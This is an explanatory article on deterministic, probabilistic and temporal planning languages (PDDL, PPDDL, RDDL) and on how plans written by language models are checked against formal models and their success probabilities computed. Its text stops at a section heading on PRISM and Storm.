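# Probabilistic and Temporal PDDL, and Their Use in Checking Language-Model Plans

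## What is a PDDL model, and why check a language model's plan against one?

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard notation for describing planning problems to a computer. A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of available actions. A solution, or plan, is a sequence of those actions that leads from the start to the goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to 1960s work on Shakey, a wheeled robot whose planning program, STRIPS, dates from 1971. PDDL followed in 1998, when the organisers of a planning competition needed one format that every entrant's program could read. Later versions added actions with uncertain outcomes, actions that take time, and rules about what must hold while a plan runs. More recently, researchers have used PDDL and similar models to test plans that language models write.

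In the original manual, *PDDL*, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) describe the language as a way to express the "physics" of a domain: what facts there can be, what actions are possible and what those actions do. They deliberately left out advice on which action to use when. A planner needs such advice from somewhere, but a checker can decide whether a given plan works from the physics alone.

### States, actions and plans

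A PDDL model has a domain part, which describes what a family of problems has in common, and a problem part, which describes one of those problems. The domain part declares predicates and actions. A predicate is a template for a fact. For example, `(locked ?d)` has a slot for a door, marked by the question mark. Filling the slot with a named door gives a ground atom, such as `(locked front)`, which is either true or false. The problem part lists the objects, the ground atoms that are true at the start, and the goal.

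A state is the set of ground atoms that are true at one moment, and any atom not in the set is false. Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a short guide to the syntax, gives this rule for the initial state. If a modeller forgets to list a door as locked, the door is therefore not locked in the model.

Here is an action:

```
(:action unlock
  :parameters   (?k - key ?d - door)
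  :precondition (and (held ?k) (fits ?k ?d) (locked ?d))
  :effect       (and (unlocked ?d) (not (locked ?d))))
```

This is an action schema, a pattern that covers every key and every door. Replacing its parameters with objects, which is called grounding, produces concrete actions such as `(unlock k1 front)`. Aiello and Georgievski calculate that a single "load" action has 45 million ground versions when there are 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations.

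The precondition is what must be true before someone takes the action, and the effect is what changes. A plain atom in the effect becomes true, an atom inside `not` becomes false, and any fact that the effect omits keeps its old value. *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* (2026) has a compact version of the definition. A ground action *a* is applicable in a state *s* if every one of its preconditions holds in *s*. Write add(*a*) for the atoms it makes true and del(*a*) for those it makes false. Applying it then gives the new state

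s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Applying an action removes its deleted facts from the state and then inserts its added facts. A plan is a sequence of ground actions in which each action is applicable in the state produced by the actions before it, and the last state satisfies the goal.

### Tracing a plan by hand

A simplified version of an example in Aiello and Georgievski's notes has a house with a locked front door and one key on a hook. Besides `unlock`, the model has an action `take`, which requires `(on-hook ?k)`, adds `(held ?k)` and deletes `(on-hook ?k)`. The goal is `(unlocked front)`.

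| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | (on-hook k1), (fits k1 front), (locked front) |
| (take k1) | (on-hook k1) is true | (held k1), (fits k1 front), (locked front) |
| (unlock k1 front) | (held k1), (fits k1 front) and (locked front) are true | (held k1), (fits k1 front), (unlocked front) |

The goal atom is in the final state, so the plan is valid. If the two actions were swapped, the plan would fail at its first step, because `(unlock k1 front)` needs `(held k1)`, which is missing from the starting state and therefore false. A checker can report the unmet condition.

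If a checker applied the effects without testing the preconditions, the swapped actions would still add and delete the same facts, and the run would end in the same final state as before, with the door unlocked. The checker can tell the possible plan from the impossible one only by testing each action's preconditions at the step where it occurs.

Modellers can also write a requirement as the condition of a conditional effect instead of a precondition, which changes what a checker can report. In Ghallab and colleagues' briefcase example, putting an object into the briefcase when the object is somewhere else is a legal action that does nothing. A checker would accept that step and find the problem only later, when another precondition fails or the goal is not met.

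### What basic PDDL leaves out

Aiello and Georgievski list seven assumptions behind classical planning, the kind that basic PDDL describes. One is that every action has a single known outcome, so in the model, turning the key always unlocks the door. But a real key can jam, and the robot arm in a University of Queensland textbook picks up its object only four times in five. Deterministic PDDL can't represent these failures, so checking a plan against such a model doesn't show whether the plan is reliable or risky.

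Actions also have no duration and happen one at a time, so the model does not represent deadlines or overlapping activities.

The planner is assumed to know the whole state, and only the agent's actions are assumed to change it. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot for which neither assumption holds. Mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, whatever the robot is doing. The robot can detect it only from inside the mailroom, and even there its sensor misses waiting mail 8% of the time.

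These assumptions allow a plan to be a fixed list of actions. An agent that knows the starting state and can predict every effect and outside event learns nothing new by observing as it acts, so a plan that reacts to events has no advantage over a fixed list. When outcomes vary, a plan that reacts to them can do better.

### Markov decision processes, policies and Markov chains

The usual model for uncertain outcomes is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, a probability distribution over next states. Most versions also attach a numerical reward to each step, and a modeller can express a goal as a reward for reaching a state where the process ends.

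artint.info's *Decision Processes*, a chapter of an online textbook, has an example small enough to keep in one's head. Sam is either healthy or sick, and each weekend Sam either relaxes or parties. A healthy Sam who parties stays healthy with probability 0.7 and falls sick with probability 0.3. Relaxing raises the chance of staying healthy to 0.95. A sick Sam recovers with probability 0.5 by relaxing and 0.1 by partying.

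A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. "Party when healthy, relax when sick" is one of the four possible policies here. A policy lets Sam respond to how things turned out, unlike a list of weekend plans drawn up in advance. Once Sam adopts a policy, no choices remain, and the result is a Markov chain, which is a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. If Sam starts healthy and follows the policy above, the probability of being healthy two weekends later is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64.

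"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system. If two parties in a row were worse for Sam than one, the modeller could restore the assumption by splitting "healthy" into "healthy and rested" and "healthy but partied last week".

Deterministic planning is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. In an MDP, an agent can usually attempt any action in any state, perhaps to no effect, and Boutilier and colleagues regard preconditions mostly as a way to save computation. But in *PPDDL1.0*, the probabilistic extension of PDDL, Younes and Littman make it an error to apply an action whose precondition fails. This stricter rule is the useful one for checking plans, because a checker is meant to detect such errors.

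### Why a language model's plan invites an outside check

An automated planner builds its plan from the PDDL model. It considers an action only if the preconditions hold in the state it has reached so far, so its plan is valid by construction. A language model generates a plan one fragment at a time, each depending on the text so far, without looking up whether `(held k1)` is true when it writes "unlock". It may have learned very well that keys come before doors. It may also write out the intermediate states on request, but those are generated text too and can be wrong. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) covers four language models on problems of 2 to 30 actions and identifies inapplicable actions as the most frequent failure.

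Checking a plan also takes less computation than finding one. Deciding whether a classical problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, but checking a given plan takes only one pass through its steps. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses a typical protocol: every line must parse as a ground action, every action's preconditions must hold in the state that the earlier actions produce, and the goal must hold at the end. The protocol doesn't compare plans with a reference solution, so an unusual plan passes if it works.

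### Finding, checking and blocking

Researchers combine formal models with language models for three different jobs, and the guarantees differ.

A search program can use the formal model to find a plan and choose the order of its actions, while the language model may still interpret the user's request. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), the order of actions in every plan comes from forward search or from a refinement that the system has checked against the full formal model. If the search succeeds, the plan reaches the goal, at least according to the formal model.

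Alternatively, the language model proposes a whole plan and a program checks it before any action is carried out. *GAVEL* (2026) describes a system that simulates the proposed actions on a graph model of the surroundings and reports failed preconditions, unmet goals and safety violations. The system makes some repairs itself. For example, if a grasp fails because the robot is too far from the object, it inserts a step to move to the object. When the graph model contains no such repair, the system sends the report back to the language model as feedback.

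The remaining use is blocking single actions during execution. *SAGE* (2026) uses about 250 lines of hand-written rules to test each action against symbolic preconditions before it reaches a household simulator. For instance, the agent must have found an object before it can open it. The system in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* also runs a search, but it too checks each call, against both the current preconditions and the application's authorisation rules.

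A gate of this kind can check each action against the current state, which helps when the world no longer matches what the plan predicted. But it judges only one step at a time. Dropping the only key down a drain may be an applicable action, yet it leads to a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached. Restricting a model to legal moves also doesn't ensure that it makes progress. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), an external validator gave language models only valid moves in sliding-tile puzzles, and none of them solved any. GPT-5-mini made nearly 47 valid moves on average, for about six moves' worth of progress. Those models are a year old now, but a move can be legal without being useful whichever model makes it.

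### How the family of languages grew

PDDL developed mostly alongside the International Planning Competition. The 1998 manual described version 1.2. For the 2000 competition, Fahiem Bacchus defined a smaller subset, and all further extensions add to that subset, according to *PDDL papers*, a reading list from ICAPS, the field's main conference. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) extended the subset to temporal problems by adding numeric quantities and durative actions (actions that have a duration). In 2004, Younes and Littman introduced Probabilistic PDDL (PPDDL), which lets an action's effects occur with stated probabilities and defines the meaning of a problem as an MDP. They built it on levels 1 and 2 of PDDL2.1, which exclude durative actions, so PPDDL does not have them.

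PDDL3, introduced in a 2005 report and used in the 2006 competition, added constraints on the whole course of a plan. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) distinguishes strong constraints from soft ones, and a plan that violates a soft constraint loses quality but stays valid. PDDL+, published in journal form in Fox and Long's *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2006), added processes and events that run without the agent, such as the charging and draining of a Mars lander's battery.

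The Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language (RDDL) departs from PDDL's format. Scott Sanner described it in 2010, and his GitHub page lists probabilistic planning competitions that used it between 2011 and 2023. PPDDL attaches probabilities to the effects of actions, whereas RDDL gives each state variable its own rule for its next value, as pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Language Description* explains.

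## How does probabilistic PDDL describe an action with uncertain outcomes?

PPDDL adds a new kind of effect to PDDL. An ordinary effect lists what an action changes, whereas a probabilistic effect lists several possible changes and the probability of each:

```
(probabilistic p1 e1 p2 e2 ... pk ek)
```

Each time an agent takes the action, exactly one of the listed effects occurs: e1 with probability p1, e2 with probability p2, and so on. The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. If the listed probabilities add up to less, Younes and Littman assign the remainder to an empty effect, which changes nothing. For example, `(probabilistic 0.9 (clogged))` clogs a drain with probability 0.9 and leaves it as it was with probability 0.1, so a drain that was already clogged stays clogged either way.

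### A car, some stops and a tyre that may puncture

In the following model, a car drives from stop to stop. Every trip punctures its tyre with probability 0.5, and the driver can change a flat tyre only at a stop that has a spare.

```
(define (domain tyre)
  (:requirements :typing :negative-preconditions
                 :probabilistic-effects)
  (:types stop)
  (:predicates (at ?s - stop) (road ?a ?b - stop)
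               (spare ?s - stop) (flat))

  (:action move
    :parameters   (?a ?b - stop)
    :precondition (and (at ?a) (road ?a ?b) (not (flat)))
    :effect       (and (at ?b) (not (at ?a))
                       (probabilistic 0.5 (flat))))

  (:action change
    :parameters   (?s - stop)
    :precondition (and (at ?s) (spare ?s) (flat))
    :effect       (and (not (flat)) (not (spare ?s)))))
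```

The requirements line lists the optional features that a program must support to read the file. The `move` action always changes the car's location, and half the time it also causes a flat tyre. After a puncture, the driver can use `change` if the stop has a spare, which uses up the spare. If the stop has none, neither action is applicable and the car is in a dead end. The probability of a dead end depends on the map and the route.

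The example is a smaller version of a domain from the 2004 planning competition. In the competition version, which Younes (2005) describes in *Tireworld*, a trip punctures the tyre with probability 0.15 and the car can carry one spare.

PPDDL is stricter than basic PDDL about actions that both delete and add the same atom. In basic PDDL, deletions are applied first under the rule from the previous section, so the atom ends up true. Younes and Littman treat an action as invalid if a single outcome both deletes and adds the same atom. Grounding `move` with the same stop in both slots produces this clash, since `(at a)` would become both true and false. No road leads from a stop to itself, so a program can safely discard that version of the action, but modellers have to watch for such cases.

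### Two uncertain effects in one action

Suppose the car also carries cargo, and each trip shakes it loose with probability 0.1. A modeller can put a second probabilistic effect next to the first:

```
(and (probabilistic 0.5 (flat))
     (probabilistic 0.1 (not (loaded))))
```

Probabilistic effects written side by side like this are independent, so their probabilities multiply. Younes and Littman define this with rewriting rules that turn any effect into a single list of outcomes. The first rule moves an effect inside the list next to it:

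e ∧ (p₁e₁ | p₂e₂) ≡ p₁(e ∧ e₁) | p₂(e ∧ e₂)

Here ∧ means that both effects happen and | separates alternatives. Applied to the car, the rule puts a copy of the cargo list inside each outcome of the puncture list. Another rule then flattens a list within a list by multiplying the outer probability by each inner one. Four outcomes result:

| Tyre | Cargo | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| punctured | kept | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
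| punctured | lost | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| sound | kept | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| sound | lost | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |

Every further two-way effect doubles the list, so ten of them would give 1,024 outcomes.

Perhaps the cargo only ever falls out because of a puncture. The modeller can express this by nesting one probabilistic effect inside the other:

```
(probabilistic 0.5 (and (flat)
                        (probabilistic 0.2 (not (loaded)))))
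```

The chance of a puncture is still 0.5, and the chance of losing the cargo is still 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But a puncture alone now has probability 0.4, both mishaps together have 0.1, and a trip with neither has 0.5 instead of 0.45. Counting how often each mishap happens separately isn't enough to tell which version is right, yet the choice affects any success probability calculated from the model.

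### Effects that depend on the state

PPDDL also has PDDL's conditional effects. `(when c e)` applies the effect e only if the condition c holds in the state *before* the action, so it can't replace nesting. If a modeller added `(when (flat) (not (loaded)))` to `move` to drop the cargo whenever the tyre bursts, the condition would test the tyre as it was before the trip. The precondition guarantees that the tyre was sound then, so the cargo would never fall out.

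Modellers can nest conditional and probabilistic effects in each other to any depth. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of an agent that delivers coffee. If the agent is in the office and has coffee, the delivery succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise, a nested effect makes the agent lose the coffee with probability 0.5, so overall it has a 0.1 probability of losing the coffee and a 0.1 probability of still having it. If it tries to deliver from outside the office, it loses the coffee with probability 0.8.

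Probabilistic PDDL allows a condition inside a probabilistic outcome, which earlier notations such as probabilistic STRIPS operators did not. This makes the description of some effects exponentially shorter, though it doesn't let modellers describe any new behaviour.

### Uncertain starting states

A problem file can contain a probabilistic effect too. Younes and colleagues use an old puzzle in which one of two packages contains a bomb:

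```
(:init (probabilistic 0.5 (bomb-in-package package1)
                      0.5 (bomb-in-package package2)))
```

Dunking the package that contains the bomb in a toilet defuses the bomb, but each dunk clogs the toilet with probability 0.05. The goal is a defused bomb and an unclogged toilet. The uncertain initial state can be thought of as the effect of an action that takes place just before time 0.

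In an MDP, the agent sees the state before it chooses an action. The bomb may start in either package, but the agent knows which one, dunks that package and succeeds with probability 0.95. An agent that can't see into the packages would have to dunk both, and the toilet stays clear through both dunks with probability 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. Anyone who reads the file as an MDP gets 0.95, even if the real agent can't see into the packages.

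### Goals and rewards

Given a goal such as `(:goal (at home))`, a planner by default looks for the policy with the highest probability of reaching it. Modellers who want to penalise actions can use rewards instead. PPDDL reserves a number called `reward`, which starts at zero. Effects can raise or lower it. For example, `(decrease (reward) 1)` can subtract one for a trip. No precondition or other condition may refer to `reward`, so the running total never affects what the agent can do, and planners can leave it out of the state.

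Declaring `:rewards` in the domain changes the default objective to maximising expected reward. The goal then only marks the states in which the process ends, though a separate `:goal-reward` line can add a one-time reward for reaching them. To maximise the probability of success instead, a modeller writes `(:metric maximize (goal-achieved))`.

According to Littman and Younes (2003), in *IPC-4 Probabilistic Planning Track*, a draft written before the competition, the probability of reaching a goal equals the expected reward when reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0. With other rewards, a policy that maximises expected reward may not also maximise the probability of success. In the reward version of *Tireworld*, a stranded driver can call for roadside assistance, which subtracts as much reward as reaching the destination adds. A policy that maximises the success probability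 makes the call and always gets there eventually. A policy that maximises expected reward gives up, because the call would cancel the reward for arriving and any further driving would reduce the total. Checking a plan against a PPDDL model therefore requires knowing which objective applies.

Programs that follow the published definitions can still handle a PPDDL file differently. PPDDL cannot specify a discount factor, the number that makes later rewards count for less, so two solvers could calculate different values from the same file. The 2004 description also rules out an effect such as `(probabilistic 0.5 (increase (reward) 1))`, because the state stays the same whichever outcome occurs and a single transition would have two different rewards. The 2005 definition allows this effect and gives it an expected reward of 0.5.

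### From the file to a Markov decision process

Once grounded, a PPDDL problem defines an MDP. In a model without numeric variables, each assignment of true or false to the ground atoms is a state, and the ground actions are the MDP's actions. The `:init` section gives the probabilities of the starting states.

To get the transition probabilities of an action *a*, Younes and Littman first rewrite its effect as one list of outcomes, as in the cargo example. Outcome *i* has probability pᵢ and contains no further chance, so it takes each state to exactly one next state. A table Tᵢ records this, with a 1 for each transition that the outcome produces and a 0 everywhere else. The action's transition probabilities are the weighted sum of these tables:

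Pₐ = p₁T₁ + p₂T₂ + … + pₙTₙ

If the car starts at `a` with a sound tyre, the sum for `(move a b)` gives a probability of 0.5 to "at `b` with a sound tyre" and 0.5 to "at `b` with a flat tyre". The last step makes every goal state absorbing, so the process stays in a goal state once it reaches one.

In Littman and Younes's 2003 draft, an action whose precondition fails has no effect, but the published language makes attempting such an action an error. Under the draft rule, a car with a flat tyre that tried to move would stay where it was, and a plan containing the mistake might still reach the goal later.

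In the 2005 version, it is also an error to act after reaching the goal. When a checker runs a fixed list of actions, a lucky run may reach the goal before the list ends. The checker has to stop at the goal, or it will report an error in a successful run.

### The same model as a Bayesian network

The table for a whole action quickly becomes too large to write out, since it has a row and a column for every state. Many MDP researchers use a dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) instead. A DBN contains each state variable twice, once for the present and once for the next step. Arrows show which variables influence which. Each next-step variable has a small table that gives its probability of being true for every combination of values of the variables that influence it.

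Younes and colleagues show how to build a dynamic Bayesian network from a PPDDL action. A variable that the action doesn't mention gets a table that copies its present value. A variable that the action certainly makes true has probability 1 of being true next. Each probabilistic effect gets an auxiliary variable that records which outcome occurred. In `move`, this variable has the values "puncture" and "no puncture", each with probability 0.5. If the outcome is "puncture", `flat` becomes true. Otherwise it keeps its present value.

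Auxiliary variables also keep the effects of a single outcome together. If a crash both flattens the tyre and scatters the cargo, `flat` and `loaded` depend on the same auxiliary variable, so the network can't combine a punctured tyre from one outcome with intact cargo from another. Ten independent mishaps need only ten auxiliary variables, not a list of 1,024 outcomes. The tables can still become large when effects have many conditions. In the coffee example, the variable for whether the user has coffee depends on four others, so its table has 16 rows.

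The translation also works in the other direction, because PPDDL can express a DBN's tables through conditional and probabilistic effects. Younes and colleagues therefore call grounded PPDDL and DBNs representationally equivalent.

PPDDL can be far shorter before grounding. With *m* objects, *n* action schemas that have *c* parameters each produce n × mᶜ ground actions. In the tyre example, the domain file has two actions however many stops there are. With 20 stops, `move` stands for 400 ground actions and `change` for 20. Apart from the roads, which never change, the state then has 41 true-or-false variables: 20 for the car's position, 20 for the spares and one for the tyre. These have about 2.2 trillion combinations. Most are impossible because they put the car in several places or nowhere, but 20 × 2²⁰ × 2, or about 42 million, put it at exactly one stop.

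### What PPDDL expresses badly

In a PPDDL model, the world changes only through the agent's actions. To include the office mail from the previous section, the modeller must make its arrival a possible effect of every action, including a "wait" action that would otherwise do nothing. In a 2003 workshop paper, Younes proposed a larger extension of PDDL with outside events and delayed effects, but PPDDL1.0 has neither.

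Sanner (2018), in *Introduction to Planning Domain Modeling in RDDL*, uses a wildfire to show how awkward this becomes. The fire spreads over a grid, and each cell that isn't burning and still has fuel may catch fire independently at every step. With *k* burning neighbours, the probability is

1 / (1 + e^(4.5 − k))

The probability is about 1% with no burning neighbours, 38% with four and 97% with eight. The grammar in Littman and Younes's draft accepts only a fixed number as a probability, not a formula that counts neighbours.

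Sanner presents the wildfire as a problem that PPDDL cannot model. The difficulty is in writing one short description that works for a grid of any size. The equivalence between PPDDL and DBNs still holds, because it is about grounded problems. For one particular grid, a modeller could list every pattern of burning neighbours with its probability. Sanner's Java simulator automatically translates the true-or-false part of RDDL into grounded PPDDL.

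Simultaneous actions are also hard to describe in PPDDL. Six lifts that can each go up, go down or stay put have 3⁶ = 729 joint actions, and a modeller would have to list them all. PDDL2.1 allows actions to overlap only if they don't conflict. But when effects are probabilistic, as Sanner notes, most pairs of actions have some chance of conflicting, so this rule would forbid nearly all overlap.

PPDDL's MDP semantics also assumes that the agent sees the whole state. Littman and Younes's draft allowed modellers to mark facts as unobservable, but the competition used only fully observable problems. A traffic controller whose sensors detect cars only at the stop line does not see the whole state. The usual model for such a controller is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that may be incomplete or wrong.

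### The same move in RDDL

RDDL avoids these problems with its separate rule for each state variable. The actions are variables too. Leaving out the spares, the tyre example looks like this:

```
pvariables {
  ROAD(stop, stop) : { non-fluent,    bool, default = false };
  at(stop)         : { state-fluent,  bool, default = false };
  flat             : { state-fluent,  bool, default = false };
  move(stop, stop) : { action-fluent, bool, default = false };
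  change(stop)     : { action-fluent, bool, default = false };
};

cpfs {
  at'(?s) =
    if (exists_{?a : stop} [move(?a, ?s)]) then true
    else if (exists_{?b : stop} [move(?s, ?b)]) then false
    else at(?s);

  flat' =
    if (exists_{?a : stop, ?b : stop} [move(?a, ?b)])
      then Bernoulli(0.5)
    else if (exists_{?s : stop} [change(?s)]) then false
    else flat;
};

action-preconditions {
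  forall_{?a : stop, ?b : stop}
    [move(?a, ?b) => (at(?a) ^ ROAD(?a, ?b) ^ ~flat)];
};
```

In planning, a fluent is a variable that can change, and a non-fluent is fixed for the whole problem. The apostrophe marks the next step, so the rule for `flat'` determines whether the tyre will be flat at that step. If the car moves anywhere, `Bernoulli(0.5)` makes the tyre flat with probability 0.5. If the driver changes the tyre, it becomes sound. Otherwise, it stays as it was. In the last block, `^` means "and", `~` means "not" and `=>` means "implies".

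PPDDL is shorter for this problem. It lists all the effects of `move` in one place, and facts that the action doesn't mention keep their values automatically. In RDDL, the effects of `move` are spread over two rules, and the modeller has to write "otherwise, no change" in each. *Fighting Wildfires*, an RDDL tutorial, describes PPDDL as more compact and convenient for some domains, giving the example of Triangle Tireworld, another problem about punctures and spare tyres.

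RDDL is more convenient when something changes that the agent didn't cause. To make a parked car's tyre leak slowly, a modeller only has to replace the final `flat` with `if (flat) then true else Bernoulli(0.02)`. In PPDDL, the modeller would have to add the leak to every action that leaves the car standing. For the wildfire, one rule covers every cell, with the formula inside `Bernoulli` and a sum to count the burning neighbours.

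Several actions can also happen at once, up to a limit set in the problem file. The tyre example needs a limit of one, or the car could move in two directions at once. A modeller can guard against this with a state invariant, a condition that must hold in every state, such as "the car is at exactly one stop". The simulator should stop if a state violates the invariant.

RDDL models partial observation with observation variables that have their own probability rules. A warning light, for instance, could come on for 90% of flat tyres and 5% of intact ones.

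Correlated outcomes take more care to model in RDDL than in PPDDL. If the rules for `flat'` and `loaded'` each contained their own `Bernoulli`, the two mishaps would be independent. To link them, the modeller samples the accident once, as an intermediate variable, and makes both rules depend on it. This variable is the auxiliary variable from the DBN construction, which the modeller writes by hand in RDDL.

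### Tools that read these models

The main current software for RDDL is pyRDDLGym, a Python toolkit that turns an RDDL model into a simulator. In *pyRDDLGym*, Taitler, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2022) describe support for MDPs and POMDPs, simultaneous actions and random outside events. They also added a block for terminal states, because RDDL originally had only problems with a fixed number of steps. The toolkit uses the OpenAI Gym interface, a standard way to connect learning agents to simulated environments.

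RDDL itself only describes a problem. As Sanner and Taitler (2024) explain in *Introduction to MDP Modeling and Interaction via RDDL and pyRDDLGym*, it contains neither a policy nor a planning method, so those have to come from other programs. pyRDDLGym's *Introduction* lists several that work with it:

- PROST, which searches by simulating many possible futures;
- JaxPlan, which improves a plan by following gradients;
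- GurobiPlan, which treats planning as a mathematical optimisation problem;
- common reinforcement learning algorithms;
- a symbolic method that can calculate the value of a policy exactly.

The version of pyRDDLGym that Taitler and colleagues describe doesn't enforce preconditions by default, which matters to anyone using it to check plans. If an agent attempts an illegal action, the simulator prints a warning, replaces the action with its default value and continues. If the user turns on enforcement, the run stops with an error instead. Taitler and colleagues also advise modellers to handle invalid actions within the rules for the variables. The tyre code above doesn't do this, so if an illegal `move` reached its rules, a car with a flat tyre would drive away and would arrive with a sound tyre half the time.

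The simulator also starts every run in the same state, so a modeller who wants an uncertain start, as in the bomb example, has to add a first step that produces it.

PPDDL has fewer tools, but people still use it. PDDLGym, a similar program for PDDL files, can simulate probabilistic effects, though Taitler and colleagues note that it doesn't support simultaneous actions or observations. ROSPlan, a robot planning system covered in *Tutorial 12 RDDL and Probabilistic Planning*, accepts both PPDDL and RDDL. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Constructing Planning Domain Models from Clinical Narratives* (2026) represents clinical procedures as PPDDL models learned from written accounts.

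Programs that solve RDDL problems often support only part of the language. PROST handles only discrete problems, and *Fighting Wildfires* notes that few planners accept the intermediate variables needed for linked outcomes. *Vejde* (2025) trains agents on eight RDDL domains from past competitions, but its experiments allow only one action at a time. They also leave out the wildfire domain because its `put-out` action has two parameters. The `move` action in the tyre example also has two.

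## How is the probability that a plan succeeds calculated?

A deterministic plan is either valid or invalid. When outcomes are uncertain, the same plan can reach the goal on one run and fail on the next, so a checker calculates its success probability, which is the probability under the model that following the plan reaches the goal. Turning this number into a pass or a fail requires choosing a threshold. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, define plan evaluation as deciding whether a plan's success probability under a given model is above a given threshold. Requiring a probability of 1 would often rule out every plan, because in many problems even the best one sometimes fails. For the same reason, Younes and colleagues ran each planner in the 2004 competition several times on every problem.

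### A fixed list of moves

Suppose the driver in the tyre example wants to get home and can take either of two roads. The short road takes three moves, and neither of the two stops along it has a spare. The long road takes four moves, and each of its three stops has a spare. As before, each move has a 0.5 probability of puncturing the tyre, and a car with a flat tyre can't move. The goal is `(at home)`, so the plan still succeeds if the tyre is punctured on the last move.

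The obvious plan for the short road is a list of three `move` actions. To find its success probability, a checker starts with probability 1 on the initial state and updates the probabilities of all states after each action. If *a* is the next action in the list, then

pₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ pₜ(s) P(s, a, s′)

The probability of each state s goes to the states that can follow it, with two exceptions. If *a* isn't applicable in s, the run has failed. If s is a goal state, the run has already succeeded and includes no further actions.

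| After | Driving, tyre sound | Stranded with a flat | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| first move | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| second move | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| third move | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The list therefore succeeds with probability 0.25. A list of four moves on the long road succeeds with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, because the tyre has to survive three trips instead of two. The spares don't help, since the list never uses them.

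Littman and colleagues define the success probability as the sum of the probabilities of all successful runs, where each run's probability is the product of its transition probabilities. Thirty coin-flip actions can produce over a billion runs. The forward calculation gives the same sum but merges runs that reach the same state at the same step, so the amount of computation depends on the number of distinct states.

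Adding `change` actions to the list doesn't raise its probability of success. The first three trips on the long road have eight equally likely patterns of punctures, and each pattern requires a different list. For instance, "move, change, move, move, move" works only if the tyre bursts on the first trip and survives the next two. With any other pattern, one of the actions is inapplicable when it is reached. Every list that can get the car home by the long road therefore succeeds with probability 0.125.

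This result depends on treating inapplicable actions as errors. If they instead had no effect, as in Littman and Younes's 2003 draft, a list of actions with a `change` after each of the first three moves would succeed with probability 1.

### A policy

A driver who can see the tyre would follow a policy: change the tyre if it is flat, otherwise move. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, as in the example of Sam's weekends. Write π(s) for the action that the policy chooses in state s, and v(s) for the probability of reaching the goal from s. Then

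v(s) = Σₛ′ P(s, π(s), s′) v(s′)

The value is 1 in every goal state and 0 in every state from which the policy can't reach the goal, including dead ends.

The calculation for the long road is easiest when done backwards from home. At the third stop with a sound tyre, the next move gets the car home whether or not the tyre bursts, so the value is 1. With a flat tyre at the same stop, the driver changes it and is then in the previous case, so the value is again 1. At the second stop with a sound tyre, the value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The same reasoning continues back to the start, so the policy succeeds with probability 1.

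On the short road, a flat tyre at either stop has value 0. The value with a sound tyre is 1 at the second stop, 0.5 at the first and 0.25 at the start. If the driver has to commit to a fixed list of actions, the short road is better, with a 0.25 probability of success compared with 0.125 for the long road. Being able to react to a flat raises the long road's probability to 1 but leaves the short road's at 0.25. A checker that evaluated only fixed lists would therefore wrongly rank the short road higher for a driver who can change a tyre.

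Some plans lie between a list of actions and a full policy. Littman and colleagues give the example of building a sand castle, where digging a moat works with probability 0.5. Building the castle then works with probability 0.5 if there is a moat and 0.25 if there isn't. The list "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.4375. A conditional plan that digs until there is a moat, but at most three times, and then builds succeeds with probability 0.469. A list with three digs has the same probability of success, but the conditional plan needs only 1.75 digs on average. A checker evaluates such a conditional plan by pairing each state with the plan's current step, and the pairs form a Markov chain.

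A plan may also leave the order of some steps unspecified. For example, a sand castle plan might have three digs and two attempts at building, with at least two digs before each attempt. It succeeds with probability 0.656 or 0.672, depending on when the third dig happens. A checker then has to report the lowest value, the highest or an average.

### When a plan can loop

If a policy can return to a state it has already visited, working backwards isn't enough, because a state's value can depend on itself. Someone who keeps trying to build the castle without a moat succeeds with probability 0.25 each time and otherwise ends up back where they started. The probability v of eventually succeeding satisfies v = 0.25 + 0.75v, so v = 1.

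If an agent waits forever, the equation for its probability of success, v, is v = v, which every value from 0 to 1 solves. *Bridging the Gap Between Probabilistic Model Checking and Probabilistic Planning* (Klauck, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) defines the success probability as the smallest solution. Here that is 0, which is correct because waiting never reaches the goal.

For large models, programs often use value iteration, which sets every value to 0, except for goal states, and applies the equation repeatedly. The sand-castle values are 0.25, 0.4375, 0.578 and so on, approaching 1. Programs usually stop when no value changes by more than a small limit, such as 0.000001.

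The change in the last round can be much smaller than the remaining error. Suppose that each attempt at some task succeeds with probability one in ten million, fails for good with the same probability and otherwise changes nothing. The true probability of eventual success is 0.5, but the first round raises the value from 0 to only 0.0000001. This change is below the limit, so the program stops and reports almost 0. Some tools offer safer methods, such as interval iteration, which keeps a lower and an upper bound and stops only when they are close together.

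### Probabilistic model checking with PRISM and Storm

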